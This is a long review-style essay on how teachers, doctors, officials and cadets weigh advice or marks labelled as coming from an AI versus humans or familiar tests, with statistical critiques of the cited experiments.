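The AI received the same ability rating whether its 5 was too low or too high. If harsh marks had the same effect, its rating should have been higher when the 5 was too low. If the reconstruction is roughly right, teachers rated the colleague about 0.7 points lower when the mark was harsh, and this drop made the difference between the two sources smaller.

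It is possible but unlikely that harshness made the AI seem more competent and the visible mistake cancelled this out. The mistake was three points in both versions, so teachers would have to consider giving 5 to good work a worse error than giving 5 to weak work, by just enough to leave the rating unchanged.

Amabile's students also had no answer key. A scathing review can be right, and a reader who hasn't read the book may take its harshness as a sign of high standards. The Greek teachers, however, had a list showing that the harsh mark was wrong. Amabile's result might apply better to essay marking, where a low mark could reflect either a mistake or a demanding marker.

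### Generous teachers

In both the harsh and lenient versions, teachers who rated the grader's ability higher also tended to give the student a higher final mark, by a similar amount (roughly 0.17 and 0.14 marks for each point of rated ability). The reconstructed values of path b have opposite signs because a higher mark usually narrows the gap in the harsh version and widens it in the lenient one.

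If teachers instead defer to a mark, leaving it in place because they think its source is able, higher ability ratings should go with larger gaps in both versions.

| Explanation | Path b for harsh marks | Path b for lenient marks |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers keep marks from graders they consider able | Positive | Positive |
| Generous teachers give higher scores to students and graders alike | Negative | Positive |
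| Reconstructed from the published results | Negative | Positive |

Some people may be more generous whenever they rate something. Scientific American describes research by the psychologist Dustin Wood, which found that how positively people rated others had changed little a year later. A generous teacher would tend to give the student a higher mark and the grader a higher rating, even if the teacher's opinion of the grader had no influence on the mark.

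Goulas and colleagues adjusted for generosity by asking each teacher to mark another exercise before the experiment, but this probably removes only part of the problem. One mark is an imprecise measure of generosity, and a teacher who marks strictly may still be kind about a colleague.

If generosity explains the link between ratings and marks, the mediation analysis would show an indirect effect even if no belief had changed any mark. The AI label lowers the grader's rating, and multiplying that effect by the link between ratings and marks gives a positive indirect effect for harsh marks and a negative one for lenient marks, as in the published results. The label's 0.3-point effect on harsh marks would still be real, because the labels were assigned at random, but its cause would be unknown.

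This explanation fits the published numbers better than the paper's own, provided that path a really is negative for harsh marks. In that case, ordinary deference makes the main result harder to explain. If teachers defer to graders they consider able, and they consider the AI less able than a colleague, they should have corrected its harsh marks more fully than a colleague's. Something else about the label would have had to outweigh that belief.

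The AI label may also have affected teachers differently. It might have raised rated ability among technologically confident teachers and lowered it among everyone else. The confident teachers could then have deferred to an AI they thought competent, even though the average rating went down. You can't detect this from a product of two averages. To test it, researchers could estimate both paths separately for confident teachers, preferably in a new sample.

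### When an indirect effect is causal

Even if the deposited data showed that both paths were positive for harsh marks, the indirect effect might not be causal, partly because the teachers rated the grader after they had entered their own mark. Imai and colleagues define a mediator as something that changes after the treatment but before the outcome.

Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that questions about the grader wouldn't influence the marks, which is reasonable because the mark was their main outcome. But the mark could have influenced the rating instead. Silicon Canals points out that teachers who kept the proposed mark might rate the grader highly to justify their decision. Teachers who changed a 5 to an 8 might rate the grader poorly for the same reason. Either would make path b positive even if beliefs had no effect on marks. A future experiment could ask half of the teachers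 for their ratings before they enter a mark and the other half afterwards, to see how much the order matters.

The ratings also weren't randomly assigned. Imai and colleagues prove that a × b measures a causal effect in this kind of model under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that the treatment is unrelated to anything else that affects the mediator or outcome, which holds here because the labels were assigned at random. The second is that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same treatment and the same measured characteristics. In the marking experiment, otherwise similar teachers who saw the same label but rated the grader differently would have to be alike in everything else that affects marks. This assumption would fail if more generous teachers both rated the grader higher and gave higher marks.

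Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students were randomly assigned to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers asked whether the public-order report made students less tolerant of the rally by making them care more about order. But conservative students might care more about order and, in some cases, be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they watched. Random assignment does not remove this link between concern for order and sympathy for the Klan.

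The data cannot confirm that the second part of the assumption holds, even in a randomised experiment. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) adds that without it, the data may not even determine whether an indirect effect is positive or negative, at least when the variables have only two values.

The beliefs can also affect one another. Suppose that believing a grader means well leads teachers both to rate it as more able and to keep more of its marks. That belief is then a common cause of the ability rating and the final mark. Researchers would normally adjust for a common cause, but here the label itself affects the belief. Imai and colleagues' proof does not cover cases that require adjusting for something the treatment has changed, so measuring more beliefs doesn't solve the problem.

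Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence both the mediator and the outcome to change the conclusion. Goulas and colleagues describe checks on their mediation results in which they add and remove the five beliefs in turn. These checks help show how the beliefs overlap, but they don't show how strong the influence of an unmeasured factor such as generosity would have to be to produce the same indirect effect.

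Goulas and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits by calling the results "suggestive" and stating that they assume no unobserved factor influences both perceptions and marks. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they attribute the difference between harsh and lenient marks to perceptions of the algorithm's competence and responsibility without repeating the assumption.

The weakness is common in this kind of research. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) write in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* that adding measured beliefs "breaks" an experiment's design, because nobody randomised those beliefs.

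### How to test the two beliefs separately

Researchers can't assign a belief to a teacher, but they can randomly assign information that is likely to change it. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) calls this an encouragement design. Alongside the main treatment, researchers try to raise the mediator (here, the belief) for some participants, lower it for others and leave it alone for the rest. In Imai's example, an experiment on immigration, researchers could use autobiographical writing tasks to make some participants more anxious.

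Goulas and colleagues similarly suggest varying a grader's accuracy record, its accountability or the quality of its explanations. Their registered follow-up does part of this by showing some teachers only an AI's mark and others the mark with a one-sentence rationale and some context. But it doesn't vary who is accountable for the mark. A rationale could also make a grader seem more able, fairer and more responsible at once.

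An experiment could separate ability from responsibility by keeping the colleague and AI labels and adding two pieces of information about the grader. Half of the teachers would learn that the grader had come within a point of the correct mark in 95% of past cases, and the other half that it had done so in 70%. Separately, half would learn that the grader has to justify its marks and deal with complaints, and the other half that it has no further role. For the AI, a named company or examination office would have that duty. Two labels, two records and two levels of responsibility would make eight groups. The information should be true, so the researchers would need to find human graders and AI systems that fit the descriptions.

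Teachers would see correct marks as well as harsh and lenient ones, because following a grader with a good record is often sensible.

The main analysis would compare the average gaps between groups, without using any ratings. If harsh marks from graders with a 95% record left larger gaps than the same marks from graders with a 70% record, this would show that information about ability affects correction. The comparison for responsibility would work the same way. Researchers could also measure the effect of the AI label among teachers given the same information about the grader's record and duties. If the label matters only because of what it implies about ability and responsibility, its effect should be close to zero in those groups. If the effect stayed near 0.3, teachers would have to be responding to something else.

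The researchers would still need to check that each piece of information changed only the belief it was meant to change. They could ask a separate random group to rate the grader without marking anything, so that the questions couldn't influence the marks. The check might well fail, because a grader with a 95% record may also seem more responsible, and the Greek teachers' ratings of different qualities were closely related. The researchers could then use how much each belief changed to estimate the two effects separately, but they would have to assume that the information affected marks only through these two beliefs.

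The results of even a successful experiment would apply mainly to teachers whose beliefs respond to the information. A teacher who is certain that no machine can mark fairly may ignore a 95% record, and their decisions would then reveal little about what happens when such a belief changes.

The experiment would also need to be fairly large. The 677 Greek teachers who saw harsh marks were enough to estimate the label's effect to within about 0.2 points. A similar number would give about the same precision for the overall effects of the accuracy record and of responsibility, because each splits the whole sample in half. Testing whether a good record matters more for an AI than for a colleague means comparing two differences, so the same precision would require about four times as many teachers, or roughly 2,700 for harsh marks alone.

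## Do doctors and officials react to an AI label in the same way?

Doctors and officials have reacted to an AI label in different ways, and most haven't reacted as the Greek teachers did. The teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from an AI. Danish family doctors gave an AI much less weight than a urine test with the same stated accuracy. Radiologists, dermatologists and Dutch civil servants mostly used advice to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an algorithm or to a person.

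### Family doctors and a urine test

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to assess six hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics help only if bacteria are causing the symptoms, and a laboratory culture takes two to four days to show whether they are. In the meantime, doctors often use a dipstick, a quick test that can detect signs of white blood cells in the urine.

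The doctors first read each patient's age, symptoms and other illnesses, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. They told 193 doctors that the result came from a dipstick and the other 179 that it came from an AI tool that predicts the culture result from the patient's medical records and dipstick. They asked the AI group to assume that the tool had clinical approval.

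Both descriptions gave the same accuracy figures. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients who test negative. In Danish primary care, the dipstick has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%. Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients who each have a 50% chance of infection:

- Of the 100 infected patients, 81 test positive and 19 test negative.
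- Of the 100 uninfected patients, 42 test positive and 58 test negative.

A positive result therefore raises the probability of infection to 81/123, or about 66%, and a negative result lowers it to 19/77, or about 25%. The negative result should change the doctor's mind more. (The experiment rounded the figures to 80% and 60%, which give 67% and 25%.)

A dipstick result moved doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. This gap doesn't seem to come from a belief that real dipsticks are more accurate than the stated figures. Before the experiment, doctors on average put the dipstick's accuracy slightly below those figures, and the gap was nearly the same among doctors who had underestimated its accuracy.

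Many doctors hardly used the AI. Huang and colleagues classed doctors as ignoring a result if their estimates moved by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. By this standard, 34.1% ignored the AI and 6.7% ignored the dipstick, so the AI description accounts for the difference of about 27 percentage points. If the doctors who ignored a result didn't change their estimates at all, the others moved theirs by about 16 points for the AI and 20 for the dipstick. So more than half of the gap in how far estimates moved seems to come from doctors who ignored the AI, and less of it from the others giving the AI less weight.

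The direction of the result mattered too. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly doctors responded to each result compared with Bayes' rule, the formula behind the calculation above. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, their estimates imply these new probabilities:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors shown a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
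| Doctors shown an AI result | 65% | 35% |

Most of the difference comes from negative results. The paper's text describes the responses to both positive and negative AI results as significantly too weak, but its table shows that the shortfall after a positive result could be due to chance (p = 0.127).

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that doctors are trained to use a negative result from this dipstick to rule out infection but had no such rule for the AI, so they responded about equally to its positive and negative results. Doctors may instead have been unsure about the AI and afraid of missing an infection. Huang and colleagues reply that this fear should have made them respond less to negative results than to positive ones, but the responses were about equal. However, negative results warranted a larger response than positive ones, so fear could have reduced that response just enough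 to make the two equal.

Doctors' weaker response to negative AI results probably led them to prescribe more antibiotics. They prescribed in about 14% of cases after a negative dipstick and about four percentage points more often after a negative AI result, a relative increase of 31%, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09). The evidence is somewhat better for patients whom the doctor had intended to treat before seeing the result. Doctors dropped the prescription in 40% of these cases after a negative dipstick and about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI result (p = 0.037), though there were only 210 such cases. After positive results, prescribing didn't differ significantly between the two sources.

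Because the patients were hypothetical, nobody can say which prescriptions were mistaken. The criticism of the doctors is that they treated two equally informative results differently. But this may have been reasonable, because the AI tool used medical records and the doctors had already seen some of the same facts, such as the patient's current prescriptions. A result that partly repeats what a doctor knows deserves less weight than its accuracy figures suggest.

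The doctors probably weren't adjusting for this overlap, because they overlooked a more obvious one later in the experiment. They saw three more patients with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. About half of the doctors read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick largely redundant, and the rest read that it hadn't. The first group should have moved about seven points less than the second, but the difference was only 0.2 points. Among doctors who had earlier seen the AI result alone, adding a redundant positive dipstick roughly doubled prescribing from a base of 8%. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they combine evidence.

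When the researchers asked doctors what they had considered, those who ignored the AI were more likely to express general scepticism or complain that they couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the additional data behind it. Nobody mentioned liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible. These answers suggest that perceived ability mattered, but the doctors gave them after assessing the patients, so some may have been justifying decisions they had already made.

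The experiment also doesn't show algorithm aversion in the usual sense, because it didn't compare the AI tool with a human source. The tool was new to the doctors, while the dipstick was part of their daily work. They might have been just as wary of an unfamiliar chemical test with the same accuracy figures. A third group with such a test would have helped separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new.

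### Radiologists and dermatologists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how doctors responded to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human specialist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training and practice in reading chest X-rays. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. The label attributed all eight diagnoses either to "CHEST-AI" or to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist, and described either source as performing on par with experts. Human experts had in fact written all the advice.

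Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. The other doctors' ratings didn't differ significantly. The label didn't significantly affect diagnoses in either group, so the radiologists thought less of advice labelled as AI but apparently followed it about as often. However, the estimates are imprecise, and radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis could have been about twice as high under one label as under the other.

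The quality of the advice mattered far more than its label. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. These figures may overstate the doctors' accuracy, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect diagnoses, or that doctors gave the ratings they thought they ought to give. The rating's mix of questions may also have contributed, since some were about the specific findings and others were general, such as how much the doctor trusted the source and whether they would consult it in future. A radiologist who dislikes consulting an AI can still agree that the X-ray shows a broken rib.

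In a second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed similar material to 223 doctors, but this time all the advice was correct. Some X-rays also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. Doctors agreed with the advice more often when it carried the AI label, which made them more accurate because the advice was always right. Their ratings of its quality barely differed (0.03 points on the seven-point scale, p = 0.77), so the label affected behaviour rather than ratings, the opposite of the first experiment. According to the abstract, doctors rated the AI's advice more highly, but the results don't support this.

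The label's effect on behaviour is also less general than the main estimate suggests. That estimate, a rough doubling of the odds of a correct diagnosis, applies to X-rays without arrows. With arrows, the same model implies that the label raised the odds by only about 20%, although the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed radiologists and the other doctors separately, the label's effect wasn't significant in either group.

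Dermatologists responded almost identically to advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022). The 37 dermatologists judged from a photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy, then saw advice and could revise their answer. The advice always came from the same AI model, which was right in 83% of cases, but half of the labels attributed it to a human. Dermatologists changed their answers noticeably in 29.7% of cases under the AI label and 29.8% under the human one. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% under both labels.

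The matching percentages come from only 37 participants, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The human adviser was also anonymous, whereas dermatologists normally take advice from colleagues they know and trust.

Vodrahalli and colleagues ran the same kind of test on lay people, whose behaviour depended on which source they thought was better at the task. On average, participants expected an AI to be better at dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, and they used advice on these tasks about six percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI. They expected humans to be better at recognising sarcasm, and they used AI-labelled advice on that task about six points less often. These differences appeared even though the instructions described both sources as 80% accurate. The researchers didn't find a clear effect of such beliefs among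 the dermatologists. They say the estimate points in the same direction as the lay result, but in their table it points the other way, and it is too imprecise to support either reading.

### Civil servants and cadets

Experiments in the Netherlands have tested whether people making a public-sector decision follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They followed it to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an algorithm or a human expert. A second experiment and a third, with civil servants, gave the same result. This suggests that officials don't defer to an algorithm simply because it is one, although the experiments could have missed a small effect.

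In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in the childcare benefits system, in which an algorithm had played a part, so they may have been unusually alert to the risk of discrimination.

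Future army officers may also differ from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task. The cadets gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test earlier, and concluded that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched the quality of the advice.

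Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets choose a military career and pass a demanding selection process, so they may have differed from the public before their training began. They are also still students, and a hypothetical target doesn't put them under the pressure a real one would.

### Does the direction of the advice matter?

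The AI label affected how Greek teachers treated harsh marks and how Danish doctors treated negative test results, so its effect may depend on what the score means for the person concerned. An overly harsh mark hurts a student, but a negative result is usually good news for a patient. The two results therefore don't support a rule that people defer to an AI when its score is severe.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025), a study of lie detection, seems to show the reverse of such a rule. Its 373 participants judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a fictitious AI's verdict, shown on a 100-point scale from deceptive to truthful. When the verdict was "deceptive", participants rated the account an average of 19.4 points more truthful than the AI had, but when it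 was "truthful", they rated the account only about 5 points more deceptive. They also moved further from the verdict when the AI was more confident, especially if the verdict was "deceptive".

The participants weren't professionals. No group saw the same verdicts attributed to a person, so the study can't show whether people resist accusations from an AI more than those from a person.

The result may not even show that people resist accusations more than other verdicts. Suppose participants would have given the average account a 64 without any help, because people tend to believe what others tell them, and then moved halfway towards the AI's score. The design implies that the AI's scores averaged about 25 for "deceptive" and 75 for "truthful". Participants would then have settled on 44.5 for "deceptive", 19.5 points above the AI's score, and 69.5 for "truthful", 5.5 points below it. Those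 distances are almost exactly what the researchers found, even though participants in this example give both verdicts equal weight.

The same arithmetic can explain why people ended up further from the AI's verdict when it was confident. A person who starts at 64 and moves halfway towards a score of 5 ends up 29.5 points from it, compared with 9.5 points if the score is 45. Loconte and colleagues didn't ask for a judgement before showing the AI's verdict, so we can't tell from their data how much weight participants gave it. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to accuse others because a false accusation has bad social consequences, and that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies. Both may be true, but the averages can be explained without them.

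Participants' independence made their judgements worse when the AI was good. With a version that was right 89% of the time, they separated true from false accounts less well than the AI's scores alone did.

### What could reconcile the results?

The table compares the experiments in which professionals received the same result or advice under different labels.

| Professionals | Compared with | Stated accuracy | Use of the AI's output | Rating of the AI |
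|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | A colleague | None | Corrected harsh marks less fully; unclear for lenient marks | Less able |
| Danish family doctors (Huang and colleagues) | A familiar test | Equal | 41% smaller change in beliefs | No direct comparison |
| Doctors reading X-rays, some advice wrong (Gaube and colleagues) | An experienced radiologist | Equal | No clear difference | Lower among radiologists |
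| Doctors reading X-rays, all advice right (Gaube and colleagues) | An experienced radiologist | Equal | More agreement | No clear difference |
| Dermatologists (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | An anonymous human | Equal | No clear difference | Not reported |

The studies may disagree partly because they compared the AI with different sources of advice. Suppose professionals always move 50% of the way towards an AI's advice, but 80% towards a familiar test, 50% towards an unknown specialist and 40% towards an ordinary colleague. The AI would then look distrusted when compared with the test, equally trusted when compared with the specialist and more trusted when compared with the colleague, even though attitudes to the AI stayed the same. This could explain why the Danish doctors seemed so much more sceptical than the radiologists. It works less well for the Greek teachers, who rated the colleague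 as more able than the AI and so would need some other reason to give a colleague's harsh mark less weight.

Knowing how accurate each source is may also make the label matter less, but it doesn't always do so. The teachers had only the label "AI" or "colleague" to go on, whereas the image-reading doctors learned that the two sources were equally accurate. But the Danish doctors also had equal figures and still treated the sources very differently, as did Vodrahalli and colleagues' lay participants. Stating an AI's accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that people believe the figure or know how to use it.

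Visible errors may lower people's opinion of an AI more than their opinion of a human. Gaube and colleagues compared how doctors in their two experiments rated correct advice without arrows. When the advice was labelled as human, the average rating was almost the same whether or not the doctors had also seen wrong advice (5.28 and 5.26). When it was labelled as AI, the average was 4.96 among doctors who had seen wrong advice and 5.28 among those who hadn't. However, the doctors weren't randomly assigned to the two experiments, which took place about two years apart. The teachers, who could see the mistake in the proposed mark, also rated the AI as less able, but this didn't make them correct its harsh marks more fully.

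Finally, professionals may rely more on their opinion of a source when they can't check its output. The radiologists could look at the X-ray and decide whether it showed a fracture. The family doctors couldn't verify a negative AI result without waiting days for a culture, so their decision depended on whether they believed the tool. This would explain why the label mattered more to the family doctors than to the radiologists, but it makes the Greek result harder to understand, because the teachers had the correct answers in front of them.

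## How do professionals judge an algorithm's ability against their own?

A reviewer who disagrees with an algorithm has to decide whose judgement is better. Label experiments change how people rate the source, but the decision also depends on how they rate their own ability. An experienced radiologist may overrule an AI they rate highly, while an unsure trainee may accept the output of a tool that both of them consider mediocre.

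### Trust and self-confidence

The engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray centred their explanation of why people use automation on this comparison. They developed the explanation in the early 1990s, beginning with Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. In their account, operators leave a machine in control when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and take over when their self-confidence is higher than their trust in the machine.

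Suppose a teacher's trust in a marking system is 6 out of 10, and their confidence in their own marking is 8. If trust rises to 7, it is still lower than their self-confidence, so the teacher will still override the system whenever the two disagree. If trust rises to 9, or self-confidence falls to 5, the teacher will keep the system's marks. People can therefore change their opinion of an algorithm without changing what they do. This might be why the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' first experiment thought less of advice when it was labelled as AI but followed it about as often.

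In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of the early research, Lee and See explain that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on other factors. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because they lack the time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

Lee and See draw on a 1995 paper by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which divides the grounds for trust into ability (the skill to do the task), integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (meaning that person well). Lee and See match these to a machine's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A Spanish police officer might trust VioGén because its risk levels have usually seemed right, because weighing 35 indicators seems a sensible method, or because the ministry built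 it to protect women.

Perceived ability corresponds closely to performance in this scheme. Perceived responsibility has no obvious place in it, since a source can be skilled, principled and well-meaning without being accountable for its mistakes. People's trust in machines may depend mostly on perceived ability. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was.

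Lee and Moray's account does not easily explain why the Greek teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less fully even though they rated it as less able. Nobody asked the teachers how able they considered themselves, but with the answers in front of them they should have been confident whichever label the marks carried.

### What makes an algorithm seem able

People who see an algorithm make mistakes can lose more confidence in it than the mistakes justify. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

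Losing faith in an algorithm after a mistake can be reasonable, because a program that gets one case wrong will often get similar cases wrong again, whereas a person may just have been tired. But many participants who had seen the algorithm forecast better than the human still bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. Reviewers may be especially prone to this, because their job is to look for the algorithm's errors.

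People's trust in an algorithm also depends on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, and became more willing to use one when the researchers made the task seem more objective. This fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that lay people preferred AI advice for dating paintings and human advice for recognising sarcasm. Castelo and colleagues' finding fits less well with an experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which people predicted how attractive one person would find another and still gave more weight to the algorithm. Perhaps that task seemed more objective than it sounds, because participants were predicting a rating that somebody would actually give.

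Qin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, that people prefer AI to humans only when they think both that the AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. For example, people may accept that an AI is better at spotting fraud but want a human therapist who will listen to their own story. The Greek teachers raised the same concern about their students' circumstances. But the meta-analysis covers people's reactions to AI and humans in general, which may not predict whether a teacher corrects a particular mark.

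Difficult tasks make people more willing to take advice, whatever its source. When Bogert and colleagues asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs, participants were less confident about the harder pictures and gave advice on them about 0.15 more weight. Labeling the advice as an algorithm's increased its weight by about 0.04 more on hard pictures than on easy ones. In the second of three experiments, the label had no clear effect on easy pictures. So difficulty seems to make people rely on advice mainly by lowering their confidence in themselves, and only slightly by making an algorithm look better than a crowd. Earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms or the opposite effect.

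In the first two of these experiments, the advice was always exactly right, so it made sense to rely on it more for hard pictures. In real work, cases that are hard for the reviewer may also be hard for the algorithm. Both can misread a blurred X-ray, for example, so a radiologist who turns to the AI because the image is unclear may be using it where it is least reliable.

Most of these experiments are now several years old, and many used simple statistical models or an unnamed "algorithm". They still help show how people revise their beliefs, but they provide little evidence of how professionals judge the ability of current AI systems.

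### Confidence in one's own judgement

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues shows the difference between doubting an algorithm and preferring oneself. They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant.

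Even people who prefer an algorithm to a human adviser may give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told some participants that advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had computed it from 314 people's estimates. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they showed algorithm appreciation but underweighted the algorithm by much more.

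Professionals may discount advice even more heavily. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 lay people the same four questions, including three forecasts. The lay participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, which suggests that they trusted their own judgement more, rather than distrusting algorithms in particular.

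When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were also less accurate than the lay participants'. Logg and colleagues blame this on the professionals' failure to use the advice. That is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than it sounds. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one:

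| Question | Advised probability | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU country, or the EU itself, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, and the advice would have looked excellent if they had come in January. Three forecasts are too few to show how much professionals lose by ignoring advice like this. When the advice came from people, the professionals largely ignored it too, but they were about as accurate as the lay participants.

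A stronger claim is that people who overestimate themselves make worse use of AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) asked 249 people recruited online to answer logic questions, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change theirs. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Those who overestimated had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly.

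However, part of this result follows from how He and colleagues identified overestimation. Suppose two people would each get two questions right without help, and both guess that they ended up with four. One accepts the AI's corrections and gets four, while the other rejects them and gets two. Only the second counts as overconfident, although both had the same ability and made the same guess. Ignoring good advice lowers a person's score, which makes a given guess more likely to be too high.

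He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that explained their mistakes. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate, but it had no significant effect overall on reliance or accuracy on the next six questions. Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial left these participants feeling superior to the AI. But people who do unusually well on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score, and they would tend to do worse on the next six even without a tutorial.

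### How radiologists combine an AI's reading with their own

A reviewer can decide whose answer to pick by comparing trust with self-confidence, but that comparison doesn't settle what a doctor who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia should believe after an AI estimates 30%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible finding, sometimes after seeing the AI's estimate and sometimes without it. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

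The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have come closer to the specialists' verdict by copying its predictions. When they saw those predictions, they moved towards them but became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with somebody who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The rule works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects its strength. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the researchers' model:

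log odds after seeing the AI = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from own reading

A person who followed Bayes' rule would have b = d = 1 and would count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

The researchers estimated the model using data from 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They used the unaided readings to calculate the odds implied by each radiologist's own judgement. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the specialists were to have found the condition, given both the radiologist's unaided readings and the AI's predictions. This let them compare how much the AI's prediction should have changed the radiologist's judgement with how much it did.

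In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. In two other versions, b was 0.25 and 0.53. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight in all three versions, but how much they underweighted it is uncertain.

A radiologist who lowers an estimate from 50% to 45% when it should fall to 30% has still improved it, so underweighting the AI's prediction can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

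Suppose half of all patients have a certain condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises its probability to 80%. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 80%. The AI also gives an estimate of 80%, based only on the same shadow. This adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 80%. Someone who treats the two estimates as independent will multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 4, get 16 to 1, and conclude that the probability is 94%.

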